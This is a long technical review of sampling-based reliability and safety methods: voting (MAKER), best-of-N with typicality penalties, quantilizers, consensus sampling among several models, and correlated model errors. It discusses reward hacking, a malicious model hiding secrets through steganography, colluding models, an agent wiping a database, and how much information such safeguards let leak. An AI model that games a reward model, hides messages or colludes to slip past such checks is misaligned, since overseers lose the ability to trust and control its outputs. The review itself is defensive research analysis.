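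Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The rules mattered more at steps where the model kept making errors. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, at most one or two steps should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. With a high length limit and a lenient program that repaired malformed responses, many more steps did, and the strict rules reduced that number. The strict rules also reject any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice, which partially verifies the answer regardless of how typical it is.

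Discarding a response turns a wrong vote into a missing one, which is much easier to correct. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) presents a theory of cooperating agents in which every failure is a missing message and every message that arrives is true. The theory doesn't cover messages that are confidently wrong, and MAKER still needs its votes for those.

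#### Models, cost and result

Meyerson and colleagues estimated several models' error rates on random steps, then projected the cost of the full run with each model. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, and gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token. But gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning phase, had by far the lowest projected cost, and they estimate that it saved thousands of dollars compared with the alternatives. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

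They set k to 3, the smallest lead with a projected success rate of at least 95%. By the formula above, reaching 95% with this lead requires an accuracy of about 99.64% per step. The first response at each step used a temperature of 0 and the later ones a temperature of 0.1, so the samples were already close to the model's most typical output. With at least three responses per step, the run took more than 3.1 million calls.

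MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps were settled after three votes, and after that, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to reach three votes would also have produced a perfect solution.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some responses read one peg in reverse, which made an illegal move with disk 13 look legal. The wrong responses chose this same move, but some then put the disk at the bottom of the peg and others at the top. An answer in MAKER consists of both the move and the resulting position, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. Grouping responses by move alone would have combined those votes and made the error a stronger candidate. The correct answer kept pulling ahead in samples taken after the decision, so the vote hadn't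 simply been lucky.

This single run shows that voting can reduce random error to almost nothing over a very long task, using a cheap model. But the task suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, every step has one right answer, and the rare outputs at each step are all mistakes, so voting can't discard a better idea. Cognizant calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves creative reasoning for later work. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle exactly, but they used the puzzle to test reliability.

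In Meyerson and colleagues' preliminary work on multiplication, the model also proposes how to break up the problem, and other calls vote on the proposals. With larger k, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. They also expect safety benefits, because developers can restrict and audit calls that each do one small job, and separate calls have less opportunity to collude. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested a model that was trying to do harm.

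### Random and systematic error

Voting succeeded in the puzzle because the model's mistakes mostly changed from sample to sample. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of models in general. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and measures systematic error. Variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and that average, and measures random error.

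If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives all its probability to the correct option in half of its samples and to one particular wrong option in the other half, its average answer gives each of the two options a probability of 0.5. The squared distance from this average to the truth is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is the systematic error. Each individual answer is also at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, which is the random error. The total error is therefore 1. If the model always picked the wrong option, the error would be 2, all of it systematic. Hägele and colleagues call the random share of the error incoherence.

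To see how repeated sampling affects bias and variance, they asked OpenAI's o4-mini the questions in GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, and collected 320 responses per question. Each response gave a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 responses and compared ten separate groups of each size. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the group size, so averaging 32 responses left about 3% of it. The bias didn't change. The experiment illustrates what the mathematics of averaging independent samples already implies.

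*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly splits the error in an answer's vote share into two terms. If the correct answer has probability p, the expected squared error of its vote share after n samples is p(1 − p)/n + (1 − p)². For p = 0.6, this is 0.24 + 0.16 with one sample and 0.015 + 0.16 with 16. More sampling shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change the second.

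A vote returns the most common answer rather than its share of the samples, so with enough samples, an answer the model gives 60% of the time wins nearly every vote. Voting can therefore do better than averaging, because a model that is right 60% of the time on a question becomes right almost every time. A wrong answer given 60% of the time also wins nearly every vote, so *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* treats a confident vote as evidence of what the model usually answers, not of what is correct.

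*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) expresses the same limit as a correlation between the errors of different samples. Voting achieves nothing if the errors are perfectly correlated. For uncorrelated errors, the paper multiplies an error rate e by eᵐ⁻¹ for m samples, which gives eᵐ. This understates the error rate of voting, because eᵐ is the chance that every sample is wrong. For e = 10% and three samples it gives 0.1%, but a majority vote between the correct answer and a single wrong one fails 2.8% of the time. The gains can still be large, and the paper cites an improvement of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the work that introduced self-consistency.

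#### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They saw this on science questions, programming tasks and questions about a model's attitude to its own safety, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Models reason longer about harder questions, which explains some of the pattern, but it also appeared among responses to the same question. There, responses longer than the median were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

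The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that approaches a function's minimum step by step. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

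Hägele and colleagues predict from this that more capable systems' failures on hard tasks will often look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, voting and related methods should remain useful as models improve. But they are extrapolating from 2025 models and from tasks with known answers. They believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and warn that systematic error could dominate where objectives are poorly specified.

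Althoubi's results seem to conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues, but the two papers vary different things. Althoubi kept the models' weights fixed, switched only their reasoning mode on or off, and compared 74,944 samples. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, and on questions with no fixed list of options, the models produced only 43 to 65% as many distinct answers. Hägele and colleagues' main result instead compares long and short responses from models that were already reasoning. When they increased the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This decrease fits Althoubi's finding. Reasoning may remove many scattered mistakes and leave the ones the model makes repeatedly, which voting does less to suppress.

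Voting may not settle a question even when the random share is high. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose this example as one of the most variable cases in the dataset. When two answers are about equally probable, √a − √b is close to zero and the bound gives almost no protection. Repeating the vote may then return a different answer.

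#### Actions that cannot be undone

Random error tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Running the whole task many times and combining the results could correct it, but Hägele and colleagues consider this impractical for agents that act in the world, because such agents usually can't undo their actions. For example, if an agent wipes a database in one run, combining that run with 15 others in which it would have left the database alone doesn't restore the data.

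MAKER avoids the difficulty by voting on proposals. The program samples several suggestions for the next move and changes the position only after one has won. An agent that manages a server could likewise sample 16 commands and run only the winner, as long as the sampling itself changes nothing. This is harder when the agent has to try something to find out what to do next. It could experiment on a copy of the server, but it couldn't take back an email sent to a customer. For actions that can't be undone, the vote has to come before the first attempt, when the agent knows least about what will happen.

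## Penalising atypical responses when a reward model chooses

Essays, plans and advice rarely match well enough for a vote, so many systems use best-of-N with a reward model instead. The quality of the chosen response often rises with N at first and then falls. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples. Jinnai and colleagues also saw a decline beyond 32 samples when the reward model had little training data. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by also considering how typical each response is when choosing.

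### Why the search finds the scorer's mistakes

Developers train reward models mostly on ordinary responses, so the scores are most reliable for those responses. A larger sample contains more unusual responses. Best-of-N returns the response with the highest score, so it can return a poor one even if the reward model overrates only one response among hundreds.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, and the scorer ranks them above the rest. Its only mistake is to give the top score to a kind of bad response that appears once in 1,000 samples, so checking it on 1,000 randomly sampled responses would reveal about one mistake. Best-of-N returns a good response if at least one sample is good and none is overrated, which has probability 0.999ᴺ − 0.899ᴺ. This probability is 10% for one sample, peaks at about 95% for 44 samples, then drops to 60% for 512 and 0.03% for 8,192.

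Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this rise and fall into a bound. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for response y, and let ε² be its average squared error over the base model's outputs. Compared with some better distribution of responses, best-of-N loses at most about

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward and C is larger when the better distribution relies on responses that the base model rarely produces. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely. If w(y) is the factor by which the probability of y changes, then w averages 1 over the base distribution and never exceeds N, so the average of w² is at most N. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average error on the chosen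 responses to √(N × ε²).

Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some cases. The best N depends on the prompt, and a developer usually can't know it in advance.

### Closeness to the other samples

Jinnai and colleagues add the minimum Bayes risk score, a response's average similarity to all the samples, to its reward. Their rule returns the response with the highest value of

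r(y) + β × (1/N) Σ U(y, y′)

where U is the similarity between two responses and the sum runs over all N samples. With β = 0 this is plain best-of-N, and with a very large β it ignores the reward. To calculate U, they convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compare the embeddings.

The added term measures how close a response y is to the model's usual output, using the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. If a system always returns y, all the probability must move to y. Each of the N samples holds 1/N of the probability, so the total work is the average dissimilarity between y and the samples. The response with the highest average similarity therefore has the smallest Wasserstein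 distance to the samples.

They also checked this on 1,000 instructions with 128 responses each. Average similarity fell with distance from the centre of the samples, with a correlation of −0.85 when they described each response by ten coordinates. This is weak additional evidence, because they derived both quantities from the same embeddings.

String probability is a poorer basis for the penalty. For a system that always returns y, the KL divergence from the base model is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of that exact string. This value ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses to one question about Broadway actors. Like any rule based on string probability, this penalty favours short outputs and ignores whether different strings share a meaning. Best-of-N with this penalty did not improve on plain best-of-N in most of the reported tests.

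The similarity version did better. The tests used two language models on general instructions and on two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Three weaker reward models made the choice and a stronger one, Eurus, judged the results. The weaker models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus. With up to 128 samples, the combined rule beat both best-of-N and similarity alone in most settings. It chose responses with lower scores from the weak reward model and higher scores from Eurus, which is the expected result if it reduces reward hacking.

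The best β varied a great deal. For two of the three reward models, it was 20 to 40 times as large on the harmlessness prompts as on the helpfulness prompts, which suggests that their scores were less reliable for judging harm. About ten prompts with trusted scores were enough to find a good β. Comparing every pair of responses takes a lot of computation, since 512 samples make 130,816 pairs, though later methods need less.

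In the server example, six of the eight answers are advice about logs. Suppose two versions of that advice have a similarity of 0.9, any other two answers have 0.4, and each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. Each version of the advice then has an average similarity of 0.79 to the eight answers, while the diagnosis and the database command each have 0.475. If the reward model scores the command 0.9, the diagnosis 0.8 and the advice 0.5, the rule returns the command for β below 1.28 and the advice for any larger β. No value of β returns the diagnosis, because it is as atypical as the command and has a lower score. If those two scores were swapped, the rule would return the diagnosis for β below 1.28. A high score can therefore outweigh typicality when β is small, but the penalty can't correct the reward model's ranking of two equally atypical answers.

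### Limiting how much more likely a response can become

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, give a reason to trust the scores of common responses more. They study a rule that chooses at random from the distribution with the highest expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This is the same as preparing for the worst case among a set of possible scoring errors. If d(y) is the amount by which the scorer overrates y, the set contains every pattern of errors for which

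Σ p(y) × exp(d(y)/β) ≤ 1

A response y can then be overrated by at most β × log(1/p(y)). This limit is 0.69β for a response with a probability of one half and 13.8β for one with a probability of one in a million. The guarantee covers the random rule but does not directly apply to rules that always return the top response.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction based on response length, and it performed as well as the earlier methods or better. Some of the benefit of typicality penalties may therefore come from offsetting the scorer's bias towards certain lengths.

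#### The chi-squared rule

With a KL penalty, the probability of a response can rise by a factor that grows exponentially with R/β. Huang and colleagues replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (w(y) − 1)² over the base distribution. Because the penalty squares the change in probability, large increases are very costly. The distribution with the highest expected reward after this penalty is

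Q(y) = p(y) × max(0, r(y) − t)/β

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below t are never returned. Above t, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, so it can't exceed (R − t)/β.

To apply the rule, a system draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate t. It then goes through the responses one by one, accepts each with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more responses makes the result more accurate without raising the limit.

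In the earlier example, suppose the overrated responses score 1, the good ones 0.8 and the rest 0.2. With β = 0.04, the threshold is about 0.41. The rule returns a good response 98.5% of the time and an overrated one 1.5% of the time. Once the system draws enough samples to run the rule accurately, drawing more doesn't change these figures.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model, OASST, was 5.6% less accurate than a single random response, while the chi-squared rule was 0.9% more accurate. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N was slightly ahead, with a gain of 13.1% against 12.4% for the largest. The rule mainly prevents harm from a poor reward model and adds little when the reward model is good. These results use the best β for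 the chi-squared rule, which favours it, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

#### A quantilizer under another name

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, limit the multiplier directly. Their penalty applies only to the part of a response's new probability that exceeds M times its old one:

Σ max(0, Q(y) − M × p(y))

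They subtract R times this sum from the expected reward. They prove that the best distribution is then the base distribution restricted to the top-scoring fraction 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, a system draws N samples and returns a random one from the best N/M. With 512 samples and M = 10, it picks at random from the best 52.

In the example, the rule with M = 10 returns a good response 99% of the time, more often than best-of-N does at its peak. As with any quantilizer, too small a fraction leaves only the overrated responses, so developers still have to choose M well. But drawing more samples no longer risks reward hacking.

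The two papers use different measures for plain best-of-N and reach different conclusions. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the ideal N, it can lose more expected reward than the chi-squared rule. Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a random one from the base model, with a tie counting as half. They prove that by this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method up to a logarithmic factor, and that the chi-squared rule can do much worse than their own rule.

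The win rate suits chat and creative writing, where people can say which of two responses they prefer but can't score either one. It is a poor measure of protection against disasters, because a wiped database and a slightly dull reply each count as one loss. Expected reward at least reflects how bad the outcome is.

### The caution experiment

*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Zhuohao Yu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Adam Block, changes the score of each response. Their method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks out situations that it predicts badly. Here, a bad prediction counts against a response:

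r(y) − λ × ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

T(y) is a list of numbers that the reward model computes ten layers in when it processes the response y. P(y) is a second, smaller network's prediction of that list. Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor on the language model's own responses to at most 5,000 GSM8K training questions, without labels showing which were correct. It predicts T(y) well for the kinds of response it was trained on and badly for unfamiliar kinds.

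They drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used OASST as the reward model. They tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and did not train the predictor on the last two. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Basis of the choice | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
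|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Typicality alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

Typicality prevented most of the decline in accuracy on GSM8K. The paper describes accuracy with both the reward model and typicality as rising steadily with N, but in its figures accuracy falls 1.5 points from its peak.

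The reward model contributed very little. At N = 512, adding it to typicality raised accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K, lowered it by 1.8 on MATH-500 and halved it on BigBench-Hard. Much of the improvement therefore comes from relying less on a poor scorer. The other methods in the comparison are all variants of best-of-N, so the experiment doesn't show whether caution beats a plurality vote.

Tests of the design support the idea that the predictor detects unfamiliar responses. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the predictor had to predict the reward model's internal numbers, but at most 74.9% when it had to predict the output of a random network. A predictor with a simpler structure made larger errors than a more elaborate one but selected better responses. The more elaborate predictor had also learned to predict unfamiliar responses, so its error was less useful for detecting them.

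### Correct answers or correctly formatted ones

The prompt told the model to end with its answer after four hash signs. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the hash signs first among 1,000 responses, and caution moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct solution with the hash signs rose from 976th to first. The appendix's two other cases follow the same pattern. The reward model's preferred responses were both wrong and badly formatted, so these cases can't show which fault the predictor detected.

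Other evidence points towards the format. Yu, Wu and Block write that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, but some don't follow the required format, and selecting by typicality at least removes those. The accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is also suspiciously low, since many of its questions have only a few possible answers and random guessing would do far better. The reward model was probably choosing responses from which the grader couldn't extract an answer, perhaps because some reached the 1,024-token limit before giving one. This could also explain how a predictor trained on school mathematics helped with unrelated tasks, if responses to both end in the same way.

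The size of this effect is unknown. A simple control would compare the methods after discarding all badly formatted responses, but the paper doesn't include one. On GSM8K, the gain of 9.6 points over reward alone could come mostly from better formatting. That would still be useful to a program that has to read the answers, but the gain would then be weak evidence that typical reasoning is better.

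Yu, Wu and Block expect their results to carry over to safety tasks, which they did not test. In their experiment, a response could fail because its format was unfamiliar, so a penalty for unfamiliarity was bound to help. Harmful responses have no such distinctive format. A command that deletes a database can look much like thousands of harmless commands, in which case the predictor's error is small and the penalty does nothing. An unusual but necessary warning could get a large penalty.

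Jinnai and colleagues' harmlessness prompts come closer to a safety test, and the results on them favour typicality. But another reward model judged those responses, and an average score is weak evidence about a disaster that happens once in 10,000 responses. A better test would mix rare harmful responses with harmless ones of the same length and format, then count how often each method returns a harmful one.

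### Which unusual responses get through

Yu, Wu and Block call the chi-squared rule too conservative. They argue that a limit on the whole distribution treats all unfamiliar responses alike, whether or not the reward model misjudges them, and so blocks better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their comparison on GSM8K favours caution. They also point out that, in Huang and colleagues' tests, the chi-squared rule did not easily beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

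The criticism is right about the result but imprecise about the cause. The chi-squared rule gives two responses with the same score the same multiplier, however strange one of them looks. The limit on that multiplier holds back rare responses. If the correct diagnosis has a probability of 2% and the limit is 10, at most 20% of administrators can receive it. Caution has no such limit. The diagnosis is almost certain to appear among 512 samples, and caution can return it every time if it scores well and looks familiar.

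If it looks unfamiliar, caution blocks it too. An unusual response y loses to a more ordinary response z whenever

r(y) − r(z) < λ × (the predictor's error on y − its error on z)

The experiment probably weighted typicality heavily. The paper's appendix gives the weight, λ, as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, and only 0.8 fits the reported accuracy. In the test of different weights, λ = 1 means typicality alone, so 0.8 apparently gives typicality four times the weight of reward. Both scores have the same spread, so a response one standard deviation less typical than another would need a reward four standard deviations higher to be chosen.

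The supporting theorem assumes that this conflict never arises. It represents responses as points in space and supposes that true quality depends only on the directions in which ordinary responses vary. A response's unusual features can then distort its score but can't improve its quality, so ignoring them doesn't reduce quality.

The assumption is reasonable for school mathematics, where most correct solutions resemble one another. It fails when the correct solution uses a method that the model rarely tries. If one response in 2,000 uses that method, a training set of 5,000 responses contains two or three examples of it, so the predictor is unlikely to learn to recognise it. The caution penalty may then rule out the solution even when the reward model ranks it first.

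## Requiring agreement among several models

The methods above rely on the output distribution of one model. If that model usually inserts a security hole in its code, code with the hole is typical, and neither a vote nor a typicality penalty will remove it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead requires agreement among several models. The paper mainly addresses harms that nobody can find by examining the output, such as secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text or images (steganography).

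If two models independently write the same output, it is reasonable to return it even if one of them is malicious, because the other model wrote it too. Long outputs almost never match exactly, so the method compares probabilities instead. If a second model gives an output about the same probability as the model that wrote it did, the second could just as easily have written it.

### How consensus sampling works

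A developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The system repeats the following steps up to R times:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

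If it rejects all R outputs, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. One output has probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.001. The two smallest average 0.0405 and all three average 0.0603, so the system accepts this output about 67% of the time when it is drawn. Another output has probabilities of 0.2, 0.001 and 0.001. The averages are 0.001 and 0.0673, so the system accepts this one about 1.5% of the time. The system draws the second output slightly more often than the first, but is about 40 times less likely to return the second in any one round.

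The safety proof is short. In a single round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest. No group of s models can give y a lower average probability than that, so the chance of returning y is at most the average probability under the s safest models. Adding this up over any set of harmful outputs shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so

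P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

The proof holds for every set of outputs, so it doesn't require a definition of harm. The quantilizer's bound has the same property, with 1/q in place of R. But a quantilizer needs one distribution that its developer trusts, whereas here the trusted distribution is an average over the safest models, which nobody has to identify. If the safest two of three models each produce a harmful output once in a million times, and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is designed to do harm.

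Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information an unsafe model can leak. They show that the system behaves exactly as if it drew R outputs from the safe models, and the unsafe models affected only which of these it returned, if any. With these R + 1 options, each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is two bits when R = 3. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so in the worst case a 67-bit secret could leak over 34 such answers.

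### The lone genius

Suppose three models receive the server administrator's question. One gives the correct diagnosis 20% of the time, and the other two give it 0.1% of the time. These are the probabilities of the second output above, so the system rejects the diagnosis 98.5% of the time. It would reject the command that wipes the database just as often if the models gave it with the same probabilities.

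Kalai and colleagues concede that their method may discard unique or seemingly superior outputs. They call this loss inherent, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. In their account, it looked like the most elegant option, and people learned only years later that the National Security Agency had built a back door into it. It is an imperfect example of a harm that inspection can't reveal, because the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson gave a public talk about the possible back door in 2007.

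The loss of unusual correct answers is unavoidable if the system has only the models' probabilities, because it can't use them to distinguish such an answer from sabotage. Other evidence can sometimes prevent the loss. The administrator, for example, can list the deleted files that programs still hold open, which would confirm the diagnosis in seconds. But when an output might contain a hidden message that no test can detect, no such check exists, and the loss remains unavoidable.

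### When the models rarely agree

If each round produces an answer with probability Z, the system abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap, Kalai and colleagues take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output and add these up over all outputs. The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common.

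With three models and s = 2, Z is at least 0.1 if the two safe models have an overlap of 0.2. For each output, the middle of the three probabilities is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, whatever probability the third model assigns. The middle probabilities therefore add up to at least 0.2, and the average of the two smallest is at least half of the middle one. The system then abstains at most 35% of the time with R = 10, and at most 1.5% of the time with R = 40. This argument requires a majority of the models to be safe. A more cautious developer could set s to 1, and the safety bound would still hold, but any one model could then block every answer by giving it a probability of zero.

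Real models overlap very little when they write long texts. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak that found this even between models trained by identical methods. Small differences in style are enough to cause it. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two equally good words, and one picks the first word 60% of the time and the other 40%. After 100 choices their overlap is about 4%, and after 1,000 it is less than one in a billion. Kalai and colleagues argue that a good model may continue in whatever style a text already has, which would slow the decline in overlap. They also expect much more overlap for short, constrained answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula.

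Grouping outputs by meaning, as a vote does, would increase the overlap between the models' outputs but lose much of the protection against steganography. A hidden message can be encoded entirely in the choice of words, so one text may contain a hidden message while another with the same meaning does not.

#### The experiments

A revised version of the paper reports two small experiments. In one, the outputs were strings of 64 random bits, and an unsafe source fixed some of the bits to encode a secret. The method suppressed longer secrets, of up to 16 bits, much more strongly than one-bit secrets, because a one-bit secret turns up by chance in half of all safe outputs.

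The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources drew ordinary images from it, and a third hid a 20-digit credit card number in each image. All 150 of the third source's images looked normal, but the hidden numbers could be fully recovered from them. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, while consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

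Kalai and colleagues accurately call this a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero. Half of all rounds should then fail, and the observed abstention rates fit that well enough for 30 prompts. The experiment confirms that the formula works as intended, but it doesn't address the main practical difficulty of finding different models that overlap.

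#### Answering every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps a record of the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes up to s of the outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the output with the highest total.

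This final step can work against the method's purpose. With three models and s = 2, the total is the largest of the three probabilities. If the system has drawn and rejected the two outputs from the earlier example, it returns the one with probabilities of 0.2, 0.001 and 0.001, because 0.2 is greater than 0.10, even though consensus sampling would almost never have accepted that output.

The new risk bound contains an extra term, (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the final step returns something harmful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible when R is large. But if Z is one in a billion and R is 1,000, the term is 0.999999 × ρ, and the proof places no useful limit on ρ. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the models hardly overlap, which is when the original method would abstain. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that every other rule either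 abstains more often than theirs or has a weaker worst-case guarantee of the same kind.

The paper's simulations seem to favour the new method, with a "safe rate" about six times as high on average. This rate is the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of runs that ended with an answer from an unsafe model:

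| Simulated setting | Method | Safe model | Unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new method returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often as the other method, but a larger share of its answers came from safe models, and under collusion this difference was very large. The better choice depends on how bad it is to get no answer. Neither column measures harm directly, because the unsafe models were simulated by distorting the safe models' probabilities, and an unsafe model can produce a harmless answer that the safe models also support.

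### Do models fail separately?

The bound holds even if the models' faults are related, but it is useful only if s of the models are safe. This is more likely when the faults are independent. If each of three models independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the probability that two or more are unsafe is 0.7%. If the faults share a single cause, so that either all three models are unsafe or none are, that probability is 5%, and using three models is no safer than using one.

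Software engineers relied on a similar assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces to 1978, several people write the same program separately and the system returns the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 versions written at two universities. They ran each version on a million test inputs, presented the results in 1985 and published a longer paper in 1986. Ganssle, who writes for embedded systems engineers, quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". A later analysis, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reported that the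 individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a random half of them, and none fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of them. Instead, they fail together on 0.25%, 100 times as often. A majority of three programs also fails on half of the hard inputs, so a majority vote is no more reliable than one program.

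The experiment covered a single programming problem, and some supporters of N-version programming disputed it. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described the work inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently. The same applies to language models whose harmful outputs are too rare to count.

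#### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models share many of their ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Some of this excess is expected, because a well-written question has a wrong answer plausible enough that people would choose it too.

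Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a second model used as a checker may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

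Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared error into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is as variable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

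When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters of the same accuracy. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

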